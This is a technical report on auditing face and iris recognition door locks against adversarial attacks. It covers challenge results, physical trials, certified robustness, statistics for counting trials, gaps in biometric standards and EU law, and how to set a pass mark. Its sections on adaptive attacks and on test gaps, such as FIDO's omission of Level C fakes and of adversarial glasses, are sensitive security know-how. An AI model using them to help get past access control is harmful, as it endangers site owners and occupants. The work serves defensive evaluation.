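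The table shows three entries from the recognition track. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, and random guessing gives 50%. PI-FGSM and SI-FGSM are variants of the fast gradient sign method. PI-FGSM puts noise in small patches, and SI-FGSM calculates the noise from several scaled copies of the picture so that it transfers better to other models.

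| Entry and defence | Equal error rate on unaltered pictures | Impersonation success, PI-FGSM | Impersonation success, SI-FGSM | Dodging success, grid of black lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma, blurring | 4.11% | 19.84% | 6.10% | 71.09% |
| Gradient Ascent, learned noise removal | 12.90% | 13.87% | 10.86% | 73.15% |
| SaeidUCC, adversarial training | 39.24% | 46.82% | 47.08% | 53.83% |

Team-Roma won, and Tremoço and colleagues credit its simple blur, which they call remarkably effective against SI-FGSM, but they did not report results for the same network without the blur. The network was also by far the most accurate on unaltered pictures, which may explain much of its lead. At a threshold near its equal error rate, about 4% of strangers would pass with unaltered pictures, so SI-FGSM may have raised that rate by only about two percentage points.

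A robustness figure can mislead when it is reported without accuracy on unaltered pictures. SaeidUCC's entry resisted the grid of lines better than the others, but it was already wrong on nearly 40% of unaltered pictures, little better than guessing, so an attack couldn't make it much worse.

The paper warns most prominently that every entry was vulnerable to the grid and to a method that corrupts the most significant part of each pixel value. But the organisers used these two methods only for dodging recognition, which leaves an ordinary door shut. The impersonation results are more relevant to access control, but they cover only two methods. The organisers prepared all the attacks in advance on one public ArcFace model, without using the entrants' networks or defences. Even with 220,000 attacks run, the results therefore measure resistance only to an attacker who knows nothing about the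 defence.

In the detection track, the winning detector missed 0.19% of altered pictures and wrongly flagged 3.47% of unaltered ones. A second version from the same team missed 0.16% but wrongly flagged 16.98%. If 500 employees each use a door four times a day, the winner would raise about 69 false alarms a day and the second version about 340. Team-Roma's detector would raise about nine, but it missed 8.73% of altered pictures.

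### Trials with people and artefacts

In a physical trial, some volunteers enrol, others wear or hold the artefacts, and the laboratory records whether the real door opens. This is the only method here that includes the lens, the lighting, the cropping software and the way glasses sit on a nose. The face paint described earlier fooled networks far less often on real people than in generated pictures, which shows why including these physical conditions matters.

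A trial needs a control in which the same volunteers try the same door, in the same light, without the artefact. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested a reflection against liveness checks that accepted most of the photographs even without it. With no control, the reflection would have looked like a highly effective attack. The laboratory also has to count attempts in which the camera never took a usable picture. Omitting these failures makes an attack look more successful than it is and, for genuine users, makes the door look more convenient than it is.

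Physical trials are slow, so they tend to be small. For example, only three people wore Cohen and Sharif's near-infrared glasses. The results apply to the people, artefacts and conditions in the trial. If volunteers wore ten pairs of glasses designed by one engineer and the system refused them every time, it might be because the system resists such attacks well or because the engineer designed weak ones. For this reason, laboratories often search for promising attacks on a computer first, then try the best ones at the door.

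### What a proof covers

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof instead of a search for attacks. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) describes the usual guarantee, a certificate of local robustness, which means that the system gives the same answer for every picture within a stated distance of a given one. If the proof is correct, no attacker can find an exception within that distance, however much computing power they have.

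Proofs are hard to obtain for ordinary networks. Zhang and Sun note that general verification tools tend to answer "unknown" for networks as large as those in modern face recognition. Another approach uses the Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how far the output can move when the input moves:

$$\|f(p+\delta)-f(p)\| \;\le\; L\,\|\delta\|$$

‖δ‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Suppose a stranger's vector is at right angles to the victim's, so their similarity is 0. To be accepted, the stranger has to turn that vector until the similarity reaches the threshold *T*. A little trigonometry shows that this is impossible as long as

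$$\|\delta\| \;<\; \frac{T\,\|f(p)\|}{L}$$

Doubling the threshold doubles the guaranteed distance, but a large *L* makes the guarantee useless. The simplest way to estimate *L* for an ordinary network is to multiply together the most that each layer can amplify a change. If each of 50 layers can at most double a change, the estimate is about 10¹⁵, and the guaranteed distance is practically zero. *SoK* (2020), a survey of the field, says that such methods usually give trivial results for ordinary networks.

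Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a change, so that *L* is at most 1. In *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) study this condition for face verification. They explain that most earlier certificates were for classifiers with a fixed list of answers, whereas face verification must handle people who weren't in the training data. This is the certified work most directly relevant to doors that use face recognition, but its experiments used a proof-of-concept implementation, not a product. Keeping *L* small also limits what a network can learn, so a buyer would need to know how much the guarantee reduces accuracy.

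Randomized smoothing works with any network. The system makes many copies of each picture, adds different random noise to each, and takes a vote. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and a share *q* of all possible noisy copies would lead to refusal, with *q* above one half. The vote is then certain to be refusal for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The laboratory can only estimate *q* from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, typically set at 0.1%. If all of 1,000 noisy copies lead to refusal, the guaranteed distance is about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies it is still only 3.8σ. More noise would extend it, but then the network has to recognise staff through that noise. The guarantee also applies only to a system that votes in this way, so a terminal that skips the vote to save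 time doesn't have it.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls smoothing and Lipschitz networks the best current methods for this measure of distance. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) extends smoothing to systems that compare vectors, as face recognition does, but says that the computation needed for the certificates still has to be reduced.

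The length of a change is a poor measure for access control. An ArcFace picture has 37,632 pixel values. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, a certificate for changes of length 1 covers an attacker who alters every value by up to 1.3 levels out of 255. An eyeglass frame that changes 2,450 values by 100 levels each produces a change of length about 19, as does making a uniformly mid-grey picture 20% brighter. A certificate of that size around the attacker's photograph would guarantee that the system refuses every picture within that distance, which might include some genuine photographs of the victim.

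A useful proof about glasses would have to cover every pattern that fits on the frame, at every angle someone might wear it, with the rest of the face unchanged. *General Lipschitz* (Oseledets, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2024) covers combinations of changes such as blurring, shifting the picture and altering its brightness curve, and notes that these are harder to certify than added noise. None of the certificates described here covers patterned glasses.

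A certificate also applies to only one picture, so certifying a laboratory photograph of a volunteer does not certify the new photograph the camera takes when that person next seeks entry. It guarantees only that nearby pictures get the same answer, which may be wrong. If an attacker has found a picture that the system accepts, a smoothing program may still certify that the acceptance is stable.

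### Testing a door that has defences

Most defences in this field did well in their designers' first tests. Berghoff and colleagues observed in 2020 that adaptive attackers, who design their attack with the defence in mind, may be able to get around any single AI-specific defence published up to then. If an evaluator uses an attack designed for the undefended system, a passed test shows only that the defence resisted an attack that didn't account for it.

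Mahmoudifar tested input cleaning by recompressing the altered pictures as JPEG files before recognition. The overall success rate of PGD, counting dodging and impersonation together, fell from 66% to 40.25%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures started at 100%, because the test used only pairs that the system had judged correctly. It fell only to 99.5%, but both new errors let in strangers whom the system had refused before the compression. Mahmoudifar points out that the attack took no account of the compression, so the gain may not hold against one that does.

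To attack such a defence properly, the evaluator has to include it in the search. JPEG compression rounds numbers, which removes the slope that an ordinary search follows, so the search can fail even when a successful attack exists. The evaluator can use a smooth approximation of the compression to choose each step and the real compression to check the result. Similarly, Soleymani and colleagues trained a network to imitate an iris program. If a defence adds random noise, the search can average over many random draws.

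In adversarial training, the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the network to resist them. With network settings *w*, the aim is

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \text{loss}_w(p+\delta)\Big]$$

The inner part is an attack, and the outer part adjusts the network against it. If the developer used a quick, weak attack for the inner part, the network may have learned to resist only that one. The evaluator therefore needs a stronger attack than the developer's and should also try changes outside the Δ used in training. Tremoço and colleagues think the success of adversarial training depends heavily on how developers implement it, so SaeidUCC's poor accuracy in the IJCB challenge doesn't show that it always lowers accuracy that much, but it is a reason to measure the loss each time.

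Detectors, liveness checks and rules about several frames add conditions that an attack must meet all at once. Let *cₖ* be the margin by which a picture, or a series of frames, passes check *k*, negative if it fails. An adaptive attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \min_k\; c_k\big(A(p,\delta)\big)$$

and the door opens if the result is at least zero. Cao and colleagues' coloured light, for example, did far better in simulation once the search took picture quality into account as well as the liveness check.

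Testing the checks one at a time can't replace a test of the whole system. Suppose 30% of attacks get past the matcher and 20% get past the liveness check. The share that gets past both could be anywhere from 0%, if no attack that gets past one check gets past the other, to 20%, if every attack that gets past the liveness check also gets past the matcher. Vendors may be tempted to quote 6%, which assumes that the two results are independent.

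The same applies to the steps before recognition. Mahmoudifar altered pictures that the software had already cropped, so the tests didn't show whether the attack would survive face detection, and the thesis says that the results don't describe the complete system. Croft and colleagues' experiments with different cropping software showed that this step can have a large effect on the results. For an end-to-end test, the evaluator has to present the attack to the camera and record whether the lock opens, with every check running in the version and settings that the site will use.

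If the system requires several frames to match, the evaluator should search for a pattern that works across a whole approach to the door, and count results per approach instead of per frame. The laboratory should also repeat the tests with genuine users whenever it switches on a defence, because every added check can cause genuine users to be refused.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a laboratory makes *n* independent attempts with an attack and none succeeds. If the attack really worked a share *r* of the time, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, the laboratory needs enough attempts to make that chance 5% or less:

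$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

For a rate below 5%, this gives 59 attempts, and for a rate below 1%, it gives 299. Successes raise the number needed:

| Successes seen | Attempts needed to claim a rate below 5% | Attempts needed to claim a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The laboratory has to choose the number of attempts in advance. If it plans 59, sees one attack succeed and then continues to 93, it gets a second chance to pass, and the confidence in the result is below 95%.

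A rate below 5% is not a strong result for a lock, because an attacker can usually try several times.

The harder requirement is that the attempts be independent. Suppose a laboratory makes ten masks and presents each one 30 times, with no successes. If each mask either always works or never does, the 29 repeats add almost no information, and the laboratory has effectively made ten attempts rather than 300. Three hundred independent failures would be enough to claim a success rate below 1%, but ten are compatible, at the same confidence, with up to 26% of such masks working. Once a mask has worked, repeats are useful for showing how reliably it does so.

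For impersonation, the laboratory also needs many pairings of attacker and target, because success can vary greatly between pairs. Thirty volunteers give 870 possible pairings, but each person appears in 58 of them, so one volunteer whose face is easy to impersonate will change many of the results together. A careful laboratory would therefore calculate its confidence from the number of people and artefacts as well as the number of attempts.

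Picking the best attack from many candidates can make it look more effective than it is. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 designs ten times each, and every design has a true success rate of 5%. There is about a 69% chance that at least one design will succeed three or more times, giving it a measured success rate of at least 30%. The laboratory should use these trials to pick the best design, then measure its success rate in new trials.

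### The golden fake

All these numbers come from attacks that the laboratory chose to try. Those attacks may not include the "golden fake" that Tekampe and colleagues described for the European research project BEAT (Biometrics Evaluation and Testing). Their example is a false fingertip made of a particular material that almost always gets past a given scanner within very few attempts.

Suppose a laboratory tests a liveness check with 100 kinds of fake, ten times each. The check catches 99 kinds every time and misses one kind every time. Its average detection rate over the 1,000 presentations is 99%, but an attacker who knows which kind works will get past it every time. A second product that misses each kind 1% of the time would have the same average, but an attacker would need about 100 tries to get past it. A buyer who sees only the average can't tell the two products apart.

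Tekampe and colleagues also propose a combined error rate for people who shouldn't get in. It weights the acceptance rate for fakes, *SFAR*, against the false accept rate for ordinary impostors, *FAR*:

$$FAR_{\omega} = \omega \cdot SFAR + (1-\omega)\cdot FAR$$

The weight ω reflects how common attacks with fakes are likely to be at the site. This helps an owner choose a threshold, because a threshold chosen only for ordinary impostors can leave a system needlessly open to fakes. But *SFAR* is an average over whichever fakes the laboratory used, so no value of ω will reveal a golden fake.

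In a milder case from the IJCB challenge, Team-Roma's detector had a 98.9% chance overall of giving a randomly chosen altered picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unaltered one. For the grid of black lines, this common measure of a detector was only 77.3%. The overall figure could stay high because the grid probably made up only about 4% of the attacks, assuming the organisers divided the dodging attacks equally among the four methods. A laboratory can avoid hiding such a weakness by reporting each kind of attack separately, with the worst result first.

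Even separate results cover only the kinds of fake that the laboratory thought of. If one recipe in 100 is golden, a laboratory that picks 59 recipes at random has about a 55% chance of missing it. Evaluators should therefore not rely on random selection, but take any fake that almost works and vary its material, lighting or pattern until it succeeds or stops improving. Their progress depends on their skill and on how many days of testing have been paid for.

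## What do current standards and laws require?

None of the standards and laws described here clearly requires a face or iris recognition system at a door to withstand an optimised adversarial attack, though several standards allow a laboratory to try one. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act mentions adversarial examples, but that rule probably doesn't apply to most door systems. Site owners therefore need to know what a laboratory had to test before issuing a given certificate.

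### Attacks at the camera: ISO/IEC 30107-3

Laboratories that test liveness checks usually follow ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the second edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3. The standard covers attacks in which someone presents an artefact, or part of their own body, to the capture device in order to interfere with the system's policy. It excludes attacks on parts of the system beyond the capture device and any assessment of the whole system's security.

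A laboratory can test the presentation attack detection (PAD) software alone, the capture unit that contains it, or the full system. For PAD software alone, the main measures are the share of attacks it classifies as genuine and the share of genuine presentations it classifies as attacks. For a full system, the main measure is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impostor attacks that the system accepts for a given kind of artefact.

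The choice of test level matters a great deal for patterned glasses. The former contractor wearing them presents a live face to the camera, so her attack depends on fooling the matcher. A test of the PAD software alone could show that it failed to flag her, but only a full-system test would show whether the door opens.

The standard has no pass mark, and ISO/IEC give reasons in its introduction why one would be hard to justify. Error rates measured with one set of artefacts may not hold for another, and a second laboratory may not be able to reproduce them. An error rate above zero proves only that the artefact can work, since a more experienced tester might succeed more often. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimate that known materials alone could give tens of thousands of kinds of artefact, and that a proper statistical analysis would take hundreds of thousands of presentations.

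A vendor's claim to have passed an "ISO 30107-3 test" therefore means little unless the vendor also says which artefacts the laboratory used, how often each one worked, and who set the pass mark.

### Security evaluation: ISO/IEC 19989

ISO/IEC 19989 adapts Common Criteria evaluation to biometrics. Part 1 contains the framework and the binding annex on attack potential, part 2 covers recognition performance, and part 3 covers PAD. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), requires the evaluator to run functional tests first, for which it sets minimum sizes and maximum error rates. The evaluator then assesses vulnerability by varying the artefacts, looking for some that work, and rating the effort each successful attack took. The product passes or fails at the level of resistance its vendor has claimed.

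Part 1 contains the most important sentence for adversarial attacks. As the FIDO Alliance quotes it, the series covers attacks on captured image data only when they exploit specific behaviour of the recognition software, "for example, algorithm weaknesses". It leaves other attacks after image capture to general IT security evaluation. An adversarial example exploits an algorithm weakness almost by definition, so an evaluator could cite this sentence to include even attacks that add only faint pixel noise.

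Part 3 applies only to products that use one type of biometric or select one from several, so it does not cover a door that combines face and iris scores. It refers to the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3, which the 2023 edition has replaced. The 2020 text of Part 3 is still in force, but DIN's *Information security*, a project entry from Germany's standards body, shows that a revision began in March 2026.

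ISO/IEC 19792, reissued in June 2025, sets out general principles for this kind of evaluation (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers recognition performance, PAD and privacy, but not databases or communication channels. The flaws Kaspersky found in the ZKTeco terminal, which let attackers read and change the user list, would therefore need a separate evaluation.

### The FIDO pass marks

The FIDO Alliance sets pass marks. Its requirements have changed several times, and its *Resource Documentation* lists version 4.1, from January 2025, as the active one. Versions 1.1, 2.2 and 3.0 have been retired. The version matters when reading an old certificate because deepfake videos, for instance, entered the tests only with version 3.1 in August 2023.

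Version 4.1 covers two programmes, one for biometric components in personal login devices and one for remote identity checks. Neither is for doors, though a door owner may well be offered a component certified under the first. It has four levels:

| Requirement | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the recognition test | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| Highest false accept rate in the laboratory | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
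| Highest false reject rate in the laboratory | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Highest acceptance rate for each kind of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

Another passage in the same document assigns the 0.01% limit to BioLevels 2 and 2+ instead. The table is probably right, because 25 people give only 300 pairings, too few to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000. At BioLevels 1 and 2, the vendor must also attest to a rate of 1 in 10,000 using its own test data, and the laboratory checks the vendor's report. For the two recognition rates, the laboratory needs only 80% confidence that the product meets the limit.

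Because the false accept rate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, the FIDO Alliance also requires the laboratory to make fakes of 15 enrolled people, using 14 production methods, and to present each fake ten times. To pass at the 7% limit, the product may accept at most 10 of the 150 presentations for each method, or at most 22 at the 15% limit.

Both limits are lenient for access control. If a fake works in 22 of 150 presentations and the tries are independent, an attacker has about a 55% chance of getting in within five tries. At 10 of 150, the chance is about 29%.

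The successes may also be concentrated on a few victims. A product that always accepted fakes of one person, and never of anyone else, would have 10 successes in 150 and pass a 7% limit. Under a 15% limit, two of the 15 people could be impersonated every time. Remote identity products face an additional limit of 4% across all kinds of fake, but a product with a weakness confined to one person and one method could still pass. The site owner would have to ask for each person's results to find such a weakness.

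### Which attacks FIDO leave out

FIDO sort attacks into three levels of effort:

| Level | Time | Skill | Equipment | Examples for faces | Examples for irises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Printed photograph, photograph on a phone | Printed photograph, photograph on a phone |
| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask, video on a screen | Print in a doll's eye, print under a contact lens |
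| C | Over a week | Expert | Specialised or bespoke | Silicone mask, 3D-printed face | Prosthetic eye |

The laboratory tests six kinds of fake from Level A and eight from Level B, but none from Level C, which includes silicone masks. Even the highest certificate therefore gives no evidence about those masks. An attack counts as Level C if any one factor reaches that level. If an expert spent several weeks designing the contractor's glasses, both the time and the skill would put the glasses in Level C, outside the test.

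If somebody published the program, the glasses could drop to Level B. FIDO plans to update the requirements when ratings fall in this way. Its rating doesn't separate the effort of finding an attack from the effort of repeating it, so an attack that was hard to find but is easy to repeat may stay at the wrong level until the update.

Four of the eight Level B methods must be tailored to the product's technology, so the laboratory can try something unusual, but FIDO's staff must approve the selection. The laboratory must also give the vendor its recipes and materials well before the test, so the test measures how the product handles attacks that its developer had time to study.

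If a product updates its stored templates, the laboratory lets it learn from genuine users and then switches the updates off for the recognition tests. Those tests would therefore not reveal the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues, in which patterned glasses gradually train the system to accept an intruder.

The other rule requires the laboratory to test both configurations of a product that uses visible light by day and near-infrared in the dark. The laboratory doesn't have to test every environment that only increases refusals of genuine users, and the certificate identifies the test environment.

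### Injection behind the camera

The main European document on injection attacks is CEN/TS 18099, which CEN published in November 2024. It covers what the standards call type 2 attacks, in which someone modifies or replaces the image data between the camera and the recognition software. According to BSI, the British standards body, it excludes presentation attacks, any other type of biometric attack, the implementation of cryptographic mechanisms, and injected material rejected for poor quality. The tests also measure whether the product still recognises legitimate users correctly.

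The specification uses the effort scale described earlier. Under the pass rule in its January 2024 draft, a single successful attack could fail a product. That is far stricter than FIDO's rule, which allows 10 successful attacks in 150.

Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the laboratory iBeta began offering vendors this testing in June 2026, at up to Level 3. The article says the international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is planned for publication in 2027.

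That version, ISO/IEC 25456, is still unfinished. A catalogue entry saved in June 2026 lists *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* as a working draft, an early stage at which much can change. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, from July 2026, reports that the European Association for Biometrics (EAB) expects the standard to weight attacks by their complexity. Until the standard is published, no product can truthfully claim to conform to it.

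FIDO's own requirements on injection attacks are much lighter. In its remote identity programme, the vendor documents its protections and the laboratory checks the documents without attempting an attack. The programme for login devices has no such requirement. The FIDO Alliance says future drafts may include penetration testing.

CEN/TS 18099 originated in remote identity checks, so it matters less for a door where attackers can't insert false images between the camera and the recognition software. Even if the owner has locked the terminal's housing and encrypted its connection, someone still needs to check the encryption, and the specification doesn't cover that check.

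### A general standard for neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029 deals directly with the robustness of neural networks, whatever their use. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing it. Part 2, from 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods, the mathematical proofs described earlier.

This approach works well for small adversarial changes if the evaluator includes them in the changes the proof has to cover. But the standard sets no pass mark for access control and has no procedure for testing a volunteer who wears adversarial glasses. An auditor could use it to test the network but would still need a biometric standard for the test at the door.

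### Do the biometric schemes cover adversarial attacks?

The talk on biometrics mentioned at the start named the FIDO, NIST/ISO and Common Criteria schemes and argued that problems specific to machine learning were "not completely in scope". This argument appears in the 2022 white paper by Berghoff and colleagues, which came out of a workshop organised by Germany's security office, the inspection companies' association TÜV-Verband and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI.

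The talk proposed several additions:

- Evaluators would test how well the model resists adversarial examples, and whether its defences work.
- "Feature checks" would show whether the model relies on irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the background.
- Further requirements would address model stealing, in which an attacker rebuilds a copy of the model and uses it to prepare attacks in private.

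The paper attributes this argument to the speaker and notes that the organisers and some of its authors may not share it. The paper's own assessment rated auditing methods as most advanced for traceability and risk management, with the most work remaining on security, safety, robustness and interpretability. The scores were based on the authors' experience and intuition.

A fairly good reply to the talk is that adversarial glasses already count as a presentation attack, because someone shows them to a camera to mislead the system. A laboratory can make a pair, test it and rate the effort, as it would with a mask. On this view, the schemes need better-informed laboratories more than new rules.

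The texts support the reply to different degrees:

| Document | Patterned glasses worn at the camera | Altered image inserted behind the camera |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Within scope | Outside scope |
| ISO/IEC 19989 | Within scope if the evaluator treats them as an artefact | Within scope if the attack exploits a weakness of the algorithm |
| FIDO requirements 4.1 | Possible if the laboratory selects them and the effort is no higher than Level B | Outside the attack tests |
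| CEN/TS 18099 | Outside scope | Within scope as a type 2 attack |

The definitions in current standards are broad enough to cover adversarial attacks. In the vocabulary that the FIDO Alliance reproduces, any object used in a presentation attack can be an attack instrument. FIDO's laboratories must also report how far they customised artefacts "for specific systems", as an attacker does when optimising a pattern against one network. ISO/IEC 30107-3 has a clause on iterative testing to find effective artefacts, and its introduction suggests assuming that the attacker always uses the best available quality.

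FIDO's rules let a laboratory test 14 ordinary kinds of fake and issue a report without trying a single adversarial object. FIDO's example lists for faces and irises contain copies of the victim, such as prints, videos, masks and artificial eyes, but no patterns calculated to mislead the matcher.

FIDO's quality check could even exclude such an object from the test. The laboratory must first confirm that each artefact is good enough to match the victim's record. One suggested method is to check whether a different biometric system without PAD accepts it. This makes sense for a photograph, which should resemble the victim on any system. Glasses optimised against one network often fail on another, so a laboratory using this method might discard glasses as badly made even though they would have fooled the product under test. FIDO allows other methods, and for glasses the sensible one would be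 to use the product's own matcher with its PAD switched off.

ISO/IEC 19989 also divides attacks between its parts in a slightly awkward way. The introduction to part 3 describes attackers who present either their natural characteristics or artefacts "holding copied or faked characteristics". It says that recognition performance protects against the first group, and that detecting artefacts generally takes different techniques. The contractor belongs partly to both groups, because she presents her own face with an object that carries no copy of the victim's. An evaluator who reads the parts on recognition performance and artefact detection together can cover her, but if two evaluators take one part each, each might leave her to the other.

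Some of the talk's concerns can't be tested by adding another kind of artefact. Making a mask or a pair of glasses doesn't measure how easily someone could steal the model, and it is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor in the training data. The schemes do permit laboratories to test objects presented to the camera, as the reply says, but they don't require it, as the talk says. The talk's modest wording, "not completely in scope", still fits the versions published since 2022.

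### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) goes further than the biometric standards by explicitly addressing adversarial attacks. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The article also covers manipulated training data and attacks on confidentiality, and therefore the backdoors and some of the model stealing that artefact tests miss.

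These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk biometric uses, and remote biometric identification is the closest of these to access control. The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The annex excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a specific person is who they claim to be.

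A door that uses one-to-one matching is therefore outside this category. An employee who taps a card and looks at the camera is claiming an identity, and the system only checks that claim. Article 15 doesn't apply to that door on biometric grounds, even if something dangerous is behind it.

A one-to-many door is harder to classify. The Act defines verification as one-to-one, so a door without cards can't easily use the exclusion for verification, even though the vocabulary that FIDO reproduces allows a person simply to claim to be among those enrolled. The door is still high-risk only if it meets the definition of remote identification. Someone who stops at a terminal and faces the camera is actively involved, which weighs against classifying the door as high-risk. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, also list confirming someone's identity solely for "security access to premises"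 among the purposes they exclude.

The answer could be different for a system that identifies people as they walk along a corridor and unlocks doors ahead of them. These people may have done nothing to start the comparison, and the system may also check the faces of visitors who never wanted to enter. The owner of such a system should assume that the high-risk rules might apply and take legal advice.

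This classification doesn't reflect the security risk. At a door without cards, an impostor can resemble any of 500 enrolled people instead of one particular person, but the Act treats both kinds of door alike if people present themselves willingly. The recitals base the exclusion on the systems' likely minor effect on fundamental rights, not on how easily they can be fooled.

A door terminal might also become high-risk through its other uses. Annex III includes AI systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of staff. If a company feeds the door's records into software that rates employees, that software may be high-risk, and the company would need to establish whether the recognition component is part of the same system.

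Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

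Even after those dates, Article 15 will not specify how many attacks a system may accept or how much effort an evaluator must put in. Berghoff and colleagues wrote that the requirements in the 2021 draft were very high-level and needed more technical detail. They wanted audit methods for all of the requirements within two to three years. The final Act leaves much of that detail to technical standards.

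### Data protection and product security law

Two other EU laws apply to ordinary doors, including those that verify one cardholder at a time. One is the General Data Protection Regulation, which specially protects biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, so an employer needs a specific legal ground to process it. Article 32 also requires security appropriate to the risk and, where appropriate, regular testing of the measures that provide it. This requirement protects the stored photographs and templates, but is much less relevant to whether an attacker wearing patterned glasses can enter the building.

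The Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital components. It lists access control readers, explicitly including biometric ones, as "important" products. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must design such products to protect against unauthorised access and may not sell them with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A manufacturer can assess its own reader if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it.

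The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't mention adversarial examples in these requirements, but its definitions may cover them. It defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". Glasses that have opened a particular model of terminal in a realistic trial seem to meet that definition, but an attack tested only as a digital overlay probably would not. If regulators read the law this way, a published physical attack could create a duty for the manufacturer of an ordinary door system that uses one-to-one matching, which Article 15 of the AI Act does not cover.

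## What must an audit specify, and how is the pass mark set?

Laws and standards mostly don't limit how often an attacker may get through a door, so the site owner has to set a limit precise enough for the auditor to test. "Secure against adversarial attack" is too vague, because an attacker with enough time, money and inside help can get through almost any door.

### The requirement

The requirement fits into one sentence: for every attack within the stated effort, and under every condition within the stated ranges, the chance that the door accepts the attacker within *n* attempts must stay below *p*∗. In symbols:

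$$P_n(a,c) < p^* \quad \text{for every } a \in \text{Attacks}(E) \text{ and every } c \in \text{Conditions}$$

- *a* is one attack, including the object the attacker brings, the person who brings it and the way she picks her victim.
- *E* is the highest effort score that the door has to withstand. Attacks(*E*) contains every attack that scores no more than this and uses only the knowledge, access and changes that the threat model allows.
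- *c* is one combination of light, image noise, distance and pose, and Conditions contains all the combinations within the stated ranges.
- *n* is the number of attempts an attacker can make before the system or a person stops her. These attempts together make up one episode.
- *Pₙ*(*a*, *c*) is the chance that at least one of the *n* attempts opens the door.
- *p*∗ is the limit that the owner sets for one episode.

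The word "every" matters because attackers choose their attack and their moment. CEN's *Biometric authentication for critical infrastructure access control* (2018), a European specification for doors inside sites such as power stations, similarly includes among its measures the highest acceptance rate of any attack method that the laboratory tried at Basic attack potential or below. The requirement above goes further because it also covers methods that the laboratory didn't try. Trials can't fully confirm that a system meets it, although one reliable attack within the limits is enough to show that the system fails.

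### Deriving *p*∗ from the loss

In a white paper from 2021, Berghoff and colleagues recommend measuring the risk of an AI system as the cost of a failure multiplied by its probability, including failures under attack. For a door, the owner has to estimate four numbers:

- λ, the number of episodes per year in which an attacker reaches the camera with everything else she needs, such as a copied card
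- *b*, the share of intruders whom the barriers behind the door, such as locked racks and alarms, fail to stop
- *L*, the loss if an intruder gets what she came for
- *R*, the average loss per year that the owner is willing to accept from such attacks

If each episode succeeds at the door with probability *p*, the expected loss per year is λ*pbL*. Keeping this at or below *R* gives

$$p^* = \frac{R}{\lambda\, b\, L}$$

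Suppose a server room holds customer records, and a successful intruder would cost the company €2 million. The owner expects one serious attempt every ten years, thinks the racks and alarms would stop half the intruders, and accepts an average loss of €10,000 a year. Then *p*∗ = 10,000 / (0.1 × 0.5 × 2,000,000) = 10%.

The weakest of these estimates is usually λ. If a serious attacker came every year instead of every ten years, *p*∗ would fall to 1%. The frequency also depends on the terminal, because one that people know how to fool will attract more attempts. The owner should therefore write the estimates next to *p*∗, so that others can see how much the result depends on them. If nobody can estimate the loss, Berghoff and colleagues suggested in 2020 that an assessment could start by rating an attack's impact as low, medium or high. This rating at least helps an owner decide which doors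 need the strictest limits.

The estimate of *b* should be for an intruder who has already copied a card and fooled a camera. Racks and alarms might stop half of all burglars, but this intruder has probably prepared for them as well.

An average loss is also a poor guide if one break-in could ruin the company. The owner can instead limit the yearly chance of a successful break-in. If the owner accepts a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year, *p*∗ is 0.001 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 2%.

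### From *p*∗ to a number of trials

Suppose the server-room door allows three attempts per episode. By the formula for repeated attempts, a 10% limit for the episode means that each attempt may succeed with probability at most

$$1-(1-0.10)^{1/3} \approx 3.45\%$$

To claim a lower rate with 95% confidence, the laboratory needs 86 independent trials without a successful attack. At 80% confidence, the level FIDO uses for recognition errors, 46 would be enough. The specification therefore has to state the confidence level.

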